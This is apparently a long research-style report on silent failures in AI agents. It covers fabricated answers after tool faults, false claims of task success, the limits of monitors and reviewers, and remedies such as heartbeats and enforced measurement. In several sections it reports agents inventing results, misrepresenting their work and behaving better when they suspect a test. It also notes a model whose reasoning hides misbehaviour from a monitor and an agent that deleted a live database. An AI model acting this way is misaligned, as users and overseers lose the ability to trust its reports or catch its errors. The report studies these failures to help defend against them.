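The experiment with varied replies is good evidence that silent ingestion happens, but silent ingestion seems to explain fewer of the fabricated answers than the researchers imply. It accounts for about 154 of the roughly 363, or 42%. Most of the others followed faults that produced a visible error. The researchers also report that agents that retried a failing request three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, while those that retried at most once did so in 20.7%. But the second group includes all the runs with partial or garbled data, in which the agent saw no error and so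 had no obvious reason to retry.

Kaynar and colleagues also found that the type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did. Together, the two explained only about a tenth of it. Much of what determines whether a particular run ends in fabrication is therefore still unknown.

### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues then tested whether a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could prevent fabrication by supervising the agent. In an early version, they only asked the monitor whether the agent's final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Like Advani's judges, the monitor could not independently check what was true.

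In the final version, ordinary code did most of the answer checking. It rejected an answer if none of the main values appeared in any tool's output, and it recalculated simple totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked only whether the answer addressed the question, but once an error had appeared, it also watched the agent's steps and could send corrections. The agent could revise a rejected answer once.

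With this monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Fabrication fell for all four agents, but Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave fewer correct answers. Its fabrication rate dropped by 6.9 percentage points and its rate of correct answers by 5.7.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It began supervising individual steps only after an error, and in 224 of these 324 runs it never intervened. Checking the answer against the tool's output didn't help much either, because if the tool returns only half of the rows, a total correctly calculated from them still matches its output.

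The shop owner's agent could make the same kind of mistake. If the shop's system returned only the first 50 of 80 requests, the agent could process all 50, confirm every payment and truthfully report that it had handled every request it received. To catch the error, a monitor would need to get the total of 80 from another source.

### Agents that don't check, or check the wrong thing

Some agents falsely report success without being misled by a tool, simply because they never test whether the task is done. In the typical false success on AppWorld, the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing and then declared the task complete. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried to place the same order two or three times, and apparently learned from the failed attempts that something was wrong.

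Agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on easy tasks, the highest share at any difficulty level, compared with 70.1% on the hardest tasks. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, while those that admitted failure made 37. Advani concludes that agents claim completion after very little exploration when a task looks simple.

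The evidence is less clear on whether longer reasoning helps. Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which its developer trained to reason before answering, had the highest share of false successes in customer service. Advani found that in its false successes, it generated arguments that the requested action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with an increase for every model.

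The second result is better evidence about reasoning in general because it compares each model with itself. Qwen differs from the other models in many ways, any of which could explain its record. The two findings are compatible, since written reasoning can help an agent notice that a result looks incomplete but can also lead it to conclude wrongly that the job is done.

Adding a separate agent to check the work doesn't guarantee that it checks for the right problems. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems on 150 programming tasks that involved security. All seven ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model. Automatic security checks flagged 252 of the 1,030 usable runs, and a manual review confirmed 170 of those as silent failures, meaning the code passed its functional tests but was insecure.

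In one case, the agent had to repair a program that let outsiders run commands on the computer. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The repair passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs. In 48.2% of the 170 cases, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 21.2% it had added one that was too weak, and in 30.6% it had introduced a new weakness.

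Four of the seven systems divided the work among several agents, often including a reviewer. These four systems produced 115 of the silent failures, and a reviewer let the problem through in at least 87 of those failures. In one case, the planning agent left out any limit on which files a user could open, the programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result because it had all the requested functions.

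The researchers traced only the failures that got through, not the problems reviewers caught, so these numbers don't measure how often reviewers miss problems. The 16.5% figure (170 out of 1,030) isn't a general failure rate either, because Bai and colleagues deliberately chose later tasks to find more examples of the patterns they were studying, and they manually reviewed only code that the automatic checks had flagged. Their definition is also narrower than false success, since it covers what the tests missed and not what the agent told the user.

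### Does training reward a finished-sounding reply?

An agent that fails to notice a problem can't report it, but some agents get an explicit error and still invent an answer. Kaynar and colleagues tested a short instruction telling agents to report missing data and never make up a value. When agents were refused permission, the fabrication rate fell from about 15% to 6%, but when they received partial data, it didn't fall (38% before and 40% after). The instruction evidently made agents more honest about errors they had seen, but didn't help when they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

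Training could explain why agents need to be told to admit failure. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader is a language model with the bias that Advani found, an agent that has failed will score better by claiming success than by admitting the failure. This is plausible, but neither Advani nor Kaynar and colleagues tested it. A test would require training the same model twice, once with a grader that checks the actual result and once with a grader that reads only the agent's account.

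Some indirect evidence comes from system cards, the testing reports that developers issue with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that misbehaviour in coding, including deception about results, generally comes from overeagerness to finish the task and from interpreting instructions too permissively. False reports became less common after OpenAI changed several parts of its training for GPT-6 Astra, including the grading. Because the changes were made together, it is unclear whether the new grading caused the improvement.

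In *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of Anthropic's system card for that model, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that honesty improved, "especially agentic honesty", while resistance to some attacks got worse. He suspects that Anthropic removed some of the training against those attacks because it encouraged dishonesty. If he is right, teaching an agent one thing can make it less honest as a side effect.

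### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI tested whether its models misrepresent their work in coding tasks, for example by claiming to have finished or verified something when they haven't. GPT-5.6 Sol did so about four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with both models at their highest reasoning setting. In a second test, the models got a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra.

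Two smaller models also improved on their predecessors in slightly updated versions of these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna more than three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

These ratios show progress between models, but users can't tell from them how many reports to doubt. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and doesn't expect the rates to match those in ordinary use. It also ran the tests without the standard instructions against deception that it includes in its own products.

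For a more realistic picture, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step in a simulation. A monitoring model then checked for misbehaviour and found minor problems in 13.62% of tasks with Astra and 19.46% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and false claims of success as typical examples, but the category includes many others. Each model's rate of false success must therefore be lower than its figure here, unless the monitor missed many cases.

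The monitor may well have missed some misbehaviour. OpenAI used it to detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Part of the drop in flagged tasks could therefore be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be being tested, in 41.1% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings. Because of this, and because it had little time, Apollo doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence of how Astra behaves in general.

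According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford said the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

Anthropic's figures show an even larger improvement. Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a review of Fable 5's system card by the company blog Digital Applied (2026). The test probably concentrated on situations likely to make a model misreport, since the older model's rate would be surprising in everyday work.

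OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in showing that their new models are more honest. But both companies report improvement, which suggests that Advani's figures, from earlier models, may overstate how often the newest ones report false success.

### From test results to everyday use

The rates for broken tools are especially easy to misread because Kaynar and colleagues planned a fault in all 2,100 runs, while a tool in everyday use may fail only occasionally. If a tool failed in 2% of everyday runs and the agent then fabricated an answer 17.3% of the time, about 3.5 runs in 1,000 would contain a fabrication caused by a broken tool. The figure could be much higher for an agent that calls dozens of unreliable services, because any of them could fail.

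Other differences could make silent failures more common in everyday use than in benchmarks. Benchmark tasks need a correct answer that software can recognise, so they leave out work whose quality depends on something the user wanted but never wrote down, such as the shop's restocking fee.

The same agent's rate can also change when its mix of cases changes. If a company's agent handled equal numbers of airline and telecom cases with the results that Advani found, about 5.8% of its apparent successes would be false. If it then handled only airline cases, the figure would rise to about 11%.

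## What happens while a silent failure goes unnoticed, and who finds it?

The harm from silent failures depends on how often they happen and how long each one lasts. Suppose an agent updates 200 customer records a day and gets 2% of them wrong, with no sign of trouble. If somebody notices at the end of the first day, there are four records to correct. If nobody notices for 30 days, there are 120, even though the agent's error rate is the same.

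A long delay in detection also makes the repair harder. After 30 days, the company has to find 120 bad records among 6,000 updated ones. By then, staff may have sent parcels to wrong addresses or invoices with wrong prices, so correcting the records no longer undoes all the damage.

### What a few random checks achieve

Even a small daily check shortens the delay considerably. Suppose an employee looks at ten random records every day and recognises any error. If each record independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the employee has about an 18% chance of finding an error on any given day. On average, the employee finds the first error after about 5.5 days, and by then the agent has made about 22 bad records.

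| Records checked per day | Chance of finding an error that day | Average days until discovery | Average bad records by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10.4 | 42 |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 | 22 |
| 20 | 33% | 3.0 | 12 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.6 | 6 |

Finding a bad record can take much longer than the average. If the employee makes ten checks a day, there is a 13% chance that they will still have found nothing after ten days, when there will be about 40 bad records.

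Rarer errors stay hidden for longer. If the agent got only 0.2% of records wrong, an employee checking ten records a day would take about 50 days on average to find an error. The agent would make about 20 bad records in that time, almost as many as before. As long as errors are rare, the number of bad records at discovery depends mainly on the share of records the employee checks, and hardly on the error rate.

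The calculation assumes that the employee recognises every error, but the programmers in the experiment with planted defects resolved only 39% of the defects. If the employee recognised errors at that rate, discovery would take about 13 days, and there would be about 53 bad records by then. Random checks of finished records also miss any work that the agent skipped.

### A personal assistant over eight weeks

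Real failures don't occur at a steady 2% a day, and many don't involve records that anyone could sample. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant agent that had run continuously since March 2026. The agent ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner messages and daily digests over WhatsApp and Discord. It had 4,286 automated software tests and 827 automatic checks of its rules and settings.

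Wu counted an incident only if it reached the live system, went through a period in which every automated indicator looked normal, and ended with a full written analysis. The 22 incidents date from 9 April to 2 June 2026. The table groups them by what hid the error from the owner.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaved differently from what the code assumed | 1 | A command missing from the Mac made a protective program report every tool as unavailable |
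| The code relied on a wrong assumption about its surroundings or input | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| One layer of software hid an error or removed its cause | 5 | A digest failed two days in a row with a general error code, while the real cause, a used-up quota, got lost on the way |
| A language model turned bad input into a false story | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
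| Somebody skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool itself failed | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu reports that the silences lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, although one outage in the paper lasted only nine hours. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and noted this in a file it had named HEARTBEAT.md, a filename that the surrounding software reserved for a special purpose. When the file contained text, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed code if nothing needed attention, then removed the code before sending the reply, so every message the owner sent got an empty answer.

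In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk kept failing because the operating system denied the scheduled job access to the disk. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded this as a normal result. An empty result could mean either that there was no problem or that the tool had been denied access.

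The failure probably went undetected for less than the full 60 days, since Wu spent weeks of that time looking for the cause of a problem that was already known.

Wu argues that how long a failure lasts depends on how far it is from anything that observes the system, not on how complex the code is. The failures that went unnoticed longest came from deployment steps, access rights and the monitoring tools themselves, where no test ran. This is plausible, but 22 incidents from one system are too few to establish it.

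### From an error code to an invented crisis

In one incident, a malformed character led to a false news analysis. A nightly job had a language model pick out interesting points from about 290 notes, piece by piece, and then combine them into a digest. Text scraped from the web contained a character the job couldn't process, so the job stopped halfway through writing a request and sent it incomplete. The receiving program returned HTTP 400, the standard code for a request that a server can't read.

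The job logged this error, but its logging function printed to the same channel as the model's answers. The script that started the job stored everything on that channel as the model's output, so the stored points included lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

In the last step, the model received this material and was told to find themes running through the notes. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the owner as an ordinary digest. Wu suspects the error messages suggested trouble at a technology platform. The system raised no alarm because each program had finished its step normally.

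Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The digest arrived on time and looked like the others, so the owner had no reason to ask questions, just as with a false report of success. The agents in the experiment with broken tools also built answers on bad data, but the researchers had caused that fault on purpose.

In another case, the system stored one of its own alerts in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model said it had received a follow-up task and told the owner to change the computer's security settings.

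The most important fix for the invented crisis was to send log messages to the separate channel that programs use for errors, which took a few characters of code. Wu also added instructions against invention to all nine jobs that call a language model. In one of them, phrases typical of unsupported causal claims became 53% to 92% less common. This measures only the model's wording, so the digests could still have contained invented facts.

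### Checks that did nothing

Of the 827 automatic checks, 67 had never checked anything. A central program was supposed to read and run a short piece of code from each check, but in these 67 the code was in a field with a different name from the one the program read. The program ran an empty command instead, which can't fail, so it recorded a pass each time. According to Wu, this went on for months, in a system that was only about three months old.

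Wu discovered the mistake while testing a new check, which still passed after Wu deliberately broke what it was supposed to guard. A report of 827 passes had looked just as it would have if all the checks had worked. In another incident, the program that summarised the checks counted only those that returned "fail" as failures and ignored those that had crashed, so it reported that every rule held.

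Wu also examined whether the checks in place at the time could have caught each of the first 15 incidents. None could have fully caught an incident, but two could have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of the kind of problem that occurred. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

The score of zero makes the checks look worse than they are, because a failure caught in time would not have become a silent incident and couldn't have been among the 15. The figure of 13 future blocks is Wu's own estimate, though the wider record gives it some support. Wu reports that no mistake recurred once an automatic scan searched the whole code for it, while a mistake that Wu had corrected in just one place turned up in eight others two days later. But the scans had been running for weeks or a few months at most.

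### Who noticed

A person discovered about 70% of the failures by reading what the system had sent. For example, the owner thought that a digest looked shallow, or asked why the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. The owner could notice the missing analysis because they expected one every day.

Software tests found almost none of the failures, partly because Wu didn't count anything the tests caught early as a silent incident. The 70% figure is more informative because it suggests that a user who knows what a good result looks like can find problems that no developer thought to test for. Wu eventually set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, without writing any code, and reports still finding more problems this way than the automated checks did.

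A language model that reviewed the previous day's messages also found real problems, including an invented claim and two faults in its own program. It wrongly reported that a complete message had been cut off, because it had seen only a sample of the text.

All these findings come from one system on one computer. Wu built and operated it, decided what had caused each failure and wrote the paper, and no independent person checked the classification. Anthropic's Claude helped to build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. The incident reports and code are public, so other researchers can verify the counts, but the explanations would be harder to verify. Wu may also have been unusually attentive, in which case people would find a smaller share of failures in other systems, or find them later.

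### A control room without alarms

Large organisations with trained staff have also assumed that a silent system was working. On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, found that it began in Ohio. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in the control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy stopped working. From 15:05, some of the company's high-voltage lines shut down after touching overgrown trees.

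The operators got no alarm when the first line failed, according to IT World Canada. The software normally alerted them to such failures, so they had no reason to think the line was out of service. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* says three lines had failed without their knowledge, so they did nothing that might have contained the outage.

A regular test of the alarm software would have shown FirstEnergy's operators that their alarms had failed. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report from the grid reliability organisation NERC, says the company had no such test. Its computer support staff didn't know for at least 40 minutes that the alarms had failed. When they learned that the servers running the software had failed too, they didn't tell the operators. In *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force criticises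 FirstEnergy for having no procedure to keep operators informed about whether their monitoring tools worked.

The regional grid operator, MISO, could have been a second source of warning, but its analysis software was effectively unavailable from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a fault, then forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but a wrong entry for another power line then kept the software from producing a usable result. MISO and FirstEnergy did talk at least three times as the trouble grew, according to *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (Shepard, 2003).

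IT World Canada reports that flickering lights in FirstEnergy's control building alerted the engineers at 15:42. By about 15:46, an hour and a half after the alarms stopped, FirstEnergy and its neighbours had begun to see the danger. The task force concluded that only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. At 16:06, another line failed and the outage spread out of control.

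The broken alarm did no harm for the first 50 minutes because there was no failed line to report. Once a line failed, the damage came within about an hour, whereas the damage from the bad customer records built up day by day. Other causes were that FirstEnergy had not analysed whether its network could withstand the loss of another line, and that the trees under its lines had grown too tall.

### A ship 17 miles off course

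On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), dates the failure to the previous day, when the cable to its GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left port.

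The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The estimate didn't account for the wind and current that were slowly pushing the ship west. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they hadn't seen them.

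The officers relied instead on the autopilot's position alarm. It had usually gone off during earlier, brief problems with GPS reception, so they had some reason to treat its silence as a sign that the position was right. But the alarm sounded only if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning were more than 200 metres apart. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, with the same heading and speed, the two positions agreed no matter how far the ship drifted, and the alarm had practically no chance of sounding.

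The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but this was not a separate check because they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. An independent radio navigation receiver on the bridge, the Loran-C, showed the correct position when the captain had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing them.

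A depth alarm would have sounded too, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, if the crew had set it to the usual 3 metres. They had left it at zero, the setting for harbours.

The crew also misread or ignored evidence that did reach them. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the expected time and took it for the one that marked the shipping lane, although it was probably another buoy about 15 miles away. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. When lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lane don't normally see, and later blue and white water ahead, the second officer acknowledged both reports but did nothing.

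The captain discovered the error only when the ship veered suddenly and he switched on a second radar, too late to avoid the shoal. By then, the failure had lasted about 33 and a half hours. The NTSB says the crew missed it for more than 34 hours, which is closer to the length of the whole voyage. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was in open water for most of those hours, and the officers could have corrected its course then at almost no cost.

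The NTSB thinks three and a half years of reliable GPS may have convinced the officers that they didn't need a second source. This resembles the complacency that psychologists saw in people watching reliable automation, although the officers had other evidence in front of them and still trusted the display.

### Backups that didn't exist

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had a system for warning staff about failed backups, but the warnings never arrived. On 31 January 2017, an engineer trying to clear a spare copy of the company's database deleted the live one by mistake. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), about 300 gigabytes had been deleted by the time the engineer stopped the command. The team looked for the daily backups and found the storage empty.

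The backup program was designed for an older version of the database, so it stopped with an error each time it ran. The scheduling software sent an email about each error, but the emails lacked a form of authentication that the company's mail system required. The receiving server rejected them, so they did not reach the staff.

GitLab's staff received no warnings, so they assumed the backups were working. They also had not enabled disk snapshots for the database servers, partly because they thought the other backups were sufficient.

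Anyone who had opened the storage or tried to restore a backup would have found the problem, but nobody at GitLab was responsible for doing either. GitLab (2017) wrote in its notes on the incident that the engineer hadn't yet worked out where the regular backups were, so checking them was evidently not part of that engineer's routine.

GitLab doesn't say when the backups began to fail. Its system automatically deleted old backups after some time, so the empty storage means either that the failure had lasted at least that long or that no backup had ever succeeded. The missing backups caused GitLab no problems until it needed one, and by then it had no way to make up for the delay in noticing the failure.

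By chance, GitLab had manually copied the database for an unrelated test about six hours before the deletion. It used the copy to restore the site, which was down for about 18 hours. GitLab lost the changes made after the copy, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without the copy, it would have lost almost 24 hours of changes.

### Why incident counts are too low

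These failures could be investigated only because they eventually became visible. A silent failure enters a public count only if somebody notices the damage, traces it to the system and reports it. With the customer records, 120 people might each find one mistake and complain separately. The company could correct the mistakes one at a time, blame typing errors and never connect them with the agent.

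In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 failures in the interaction between people and AI agents, taken from two databases of publicly reported incidents that had caused harm or controversy. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's live database in July 2025 and then admitted it. A deleted database is hard to overlook and readily attracts reporters, but an agent that got four customer records slightly wrong each day would probably never appear in either incident collection.

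The databases are incomplete even for reported incidents. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from one database and 16 from the other, and found only six in both. If the two databases had collected incidents independently and each incident had been equally likely to be included, that overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in total, compared with the 30 different incidents they contain.

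This estimate is rough because the numbers are small and the databases may give the same incident different titles. It is more likely to be too low than too high, since both databases rely on press reports and so tend to miss the same cases. Above all, it leaves out failures that nobody noticed, because those could not appear in either database.

The researchers' database search also missed some incidents. They checked a sample of 280 records that the search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the other unselected records were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents in total, a third as many as it found.

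The records also rarely show whether an agent was working in the background or needed approval for its actions, so researchers can't use them to compare how often closely supervised and unsupervised agents fail. Wu suggests that every incident report should include how long the failure went unnoticed and who found it.

A short study is especially likely to miss failures that go unnoticed for a long time. A failure that takes ten weeks to discover can appear in an eight-week study only if it began before the study did. Wu's 22 incidents therefore probably include too few of the longest failures, and they exclude any that were still unnoticed in June 2026.

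Better supervision can make an agent look less reliable. A company that starts checking ten records a day may report its first incident within a week, though the agent is no less reliable than before. Another company with the same agent may report no incidents because it never checks.

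## How can an agent stay quiet without hiding its failures?

A user can receive few messages and still learn of failures if something other than the user checks for them. Engineers and researchers have tried several ways of doing this. Each catches some kinds of failure and misses others, so what the user can conclude from silence depends on the method.

### A signal that stops when the agent does

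Fire alarm engineers had to account for cut wires. In a supervised circuit, a small current runs all the time from the control panel through the detectors to a resistor at the far end and back. A triggered smoke detector lets more current through, while a broken wire stops it, so the panel can distinguish a broken wire from the absence of a fire. People in the building hear nothing when all is normal, but the panel constantly receives evidence that the circuit works.

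A heartbeat does the same for software. The job sends a short signal at known times, and a separate program raises an alarm if the signal is late. The two programs have to run on different computers, because a restart would stop both if they shared one. If the user gets no alarm, she can conclude that the signal arrived on time, provided the monitoring program is working.

A user who receives an agent's heartbeat can't conclude that the work is right. An agent that fails to deduct a restocking fee still sends its heartbeat on time. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nightly runs fail and that the agent reports 20 of the failures. If the job crashed or never started on 30 of the other 80 nights, missing heartbeats reveal those 30 failures. Among the nights with no sign of failure, the share that succeeded rises from 91.8% to 94.7%, but 50 failures stay hidden.

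OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a feature called a heartbeat. According to the documentation page *Heartbeat*, the software wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins) so that it can raise anything that needs the user's attention. If nothing does, the agent answers with a fixed code that the software hides, so the user sees only alerts.

As with the Unix convention, the user can't tell from silence alone what happened, because an hour without messages can mean that the agent checked twice and found nothing, or that it didn't check. OpenClaw skips a check outside the hours the user has set, while the agent is busy with other work, when the agent's checklist exists but is empty, or when the software has no address for the owner. If the user turns off scheduled jobs, these checks stop too, even though the heartbeat setting still shows an interval.

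Hiding "nothing to report" messages can also hide a warning. OpenClaw still accepts an older code for "nothing to report" at the start or end of an answer, and drops the whole answer if the rest is no longer than 300 characters. If a model wrote the code and then added that 40 refunds had bounced, the user would not see that warning. The documented instruction is to leave the code out of alerts, but this protects the user only if the model follows it.

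According to an older copy of the OpenClaw page, by default the agent ran its checks but the software did not send the results anywhere unless the user had chosen a destination. Users who kept that default would have heard nothing from these checks, whatever the agent found. In the newer version, alerts go to the owner's direct messages.

Users can make the feature closer to a true heartbeat with a setting that shows the all-clear messages. At the default interval, they would get up to 48 messages a day, which few people would keep reading. Each check is also a full run of the model, whereas an ordinary program can send a bare signal with very little computation. OpenClaw estimates that a run uses about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) when it includes the whole conversation, and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session.

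Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in the agent Hermes, which sends nothing when it has nothing to report but keeps failures visible. Hermes counts a check as soon as it starts, so the count is, according to the documentation, "not proof of a successful model response or outbound delivery". If several checks come due while Hermes isn't running, it later performs only one, so its messages don't show how many it missed.

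Neither agent can report that its own scheduler has stopped. The OpenClaw user augmentedthinker describes an evening when the 8:30 check never began because the background program that starts the checks had frozen. The agent's instructions were correct, but nothing had started the agent so that it could follow them. This is one user's account of one incident, but the weakness is in the design, and only a monitor running outside the agent's own software can remove it.

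### Measuring before claiming success

A heartbeat doesn't make the "done" message any more reliable. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested whether agents make fewer false claims if they must measure their work before reporting success.

The agents designed simple mechanical parts, such as a washer, a pulley or a plate with four holes, by writing code for a design program. This work suits the question because software can measure a finished part exactly. The researchers wrote 13 tasks with 122 automatic checks on dimensions, hole positions, volume and similar properties. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) tried each task three times under each set of rules, for 156 attempts per set.

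Under the simplest rules, the agent wrote its code once and stated whether it was done. It claimed success in 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 of them, it had made a valid part that broke at least one requirement, and the researchers counted these as silent failures.

Under the stricter rules, the software ran the agent's code and returned measurements of the part. It didn't reveal the target values or whether the part passed, so the agent itself had to compare the measurements with the specification. If the agent changed its code and claimed success in the same message, the software didn't accept the claim until the agent had received measurements of the new version.

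| Rules | Silent failures (of 156) | Claims of success that were true | Attempts with a correct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 22 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Measurements, but claims accepted at any time | 14 | 67.6% | 64.1% |
| Measurements required before a claim | 5 | 96.0% | 77.6% |
| A separate checker decides | 4 | 95.5% | 61.5% |

The second row suggests that giving agents measurements does little to make their claims more accurate unless they also have to wait for the measurements. The evidence is stronger for false claims in general than for silent failures, because the drop in silent failures from 14 to 5 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.056). The researchers also ran two of the four models under the looser rule three months later than under the strict one.

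The rise from 64.1% to 96.0% overstates how many silent failures the rule prevents. In 33 of the false claims under the simplest rules, the code hadn't produced a valid part, and a user would soon have noticed. Among claims that came with a valid part, the share that were true rose from 82% to 96%. One task also inflates the counts, because its description of a bracket's depth can be read two ways. Without that task, silent failures still fall from 16 to 2 of 144.

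In the version with a separate checker, the same model acted as planner, programmer and checker. This version had about as few silent failures, but it produced no more correct parts than a single attempt, and the checker held back 11 correct parts. Having the agent wait for measurements was simpler and worked better.

An agent can still measure a fault and claim success. In one of the five remaining silent failures, DeepSeek-V3.2 designed a metal sleeve 30 millimetres long, but its hole stopped after 15. The measurements showed this, and in its last reply the agent mentioned that the hole was half the required length, then declared the task done.

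The stricter rules used about 4,400 tokens per attempt, compared with 950 for a single try, but that increase is acceptable for most jobs. The low rate of false success in Advani's telecom runs, where a simulated customer could check the work, also suggests that checking helps. However, checking requires a standard to compare the work against, which is harder to provide than the extra tokens. In the design tasks, the specification gave every dimension, while the shop's instructions never mentioned a restocking fee.

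### Taking the decision away from the model

Measurements can be wrong too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies cases where an online service's API, the interface through which other programs request its data, returns false data without an error. For example, if a request for the number of human samples in a database gets the filter's name slightly wrong, some databases ignore the filter, count every sample and return the standard code for success. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 let at least one plausible mistake pass similarly, and some counts were up to 691 times too large.

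To test how agents handle such data, the researchers built a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents to count the records that met two or three conditions. Seven models with publicly downloadable weights gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a planted fault.

The researchers' remedy, SilentGuard, works in the harness, the software that carries out the agent's requests. It sends extra queries to the same service and tests whether the answers are consistent. For the shop's return requests, one such test would be:

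N(damaged) + N(not damaged) = N(all)

Suppose 12 of 80 requests concern damaged goods. A service that ignores the filter returns a count of 80 for damaged goods and 80 again for undamaged goods. These add up to 160, more than the total number of requests, so even someone who doesn't know the correct counts can tell that the service didn't apply the filter correctly.

If the test fails, SilentGuard repeats the request once. If the test fails again, SilentGuard hides the suspect number from the agent and names any other tool that could redo the step. It then accepts only a count that has passed the test. After rejecting two more counts, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

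Dip and colleagues compared this with gentler responses to the same failed test. The range in the table covers the seven models.

| Response to a failed test | Wrong answers when there was a fault | Range across models | Correct answers when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warning to the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
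| Software withholds the number | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone barely helped. In an earlier version of the test, agents still reported the suspect number in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. The warning did lower their stated confidence, which averaged 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. A careful reader might have caught some of those, but a program that takes only the number from the answer would have missed them all.

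Allowing agents to give no number made a large difference, but only if they had also been warned. With a general instruction to be cautious, 73.3% of answers were still wrong. Even with both the warning and the permission, one model gave a wrong answer in 59% of runs, so users would have to know which model they had before relying on this approach. Enforcement by the software made the choice of model matter much less.

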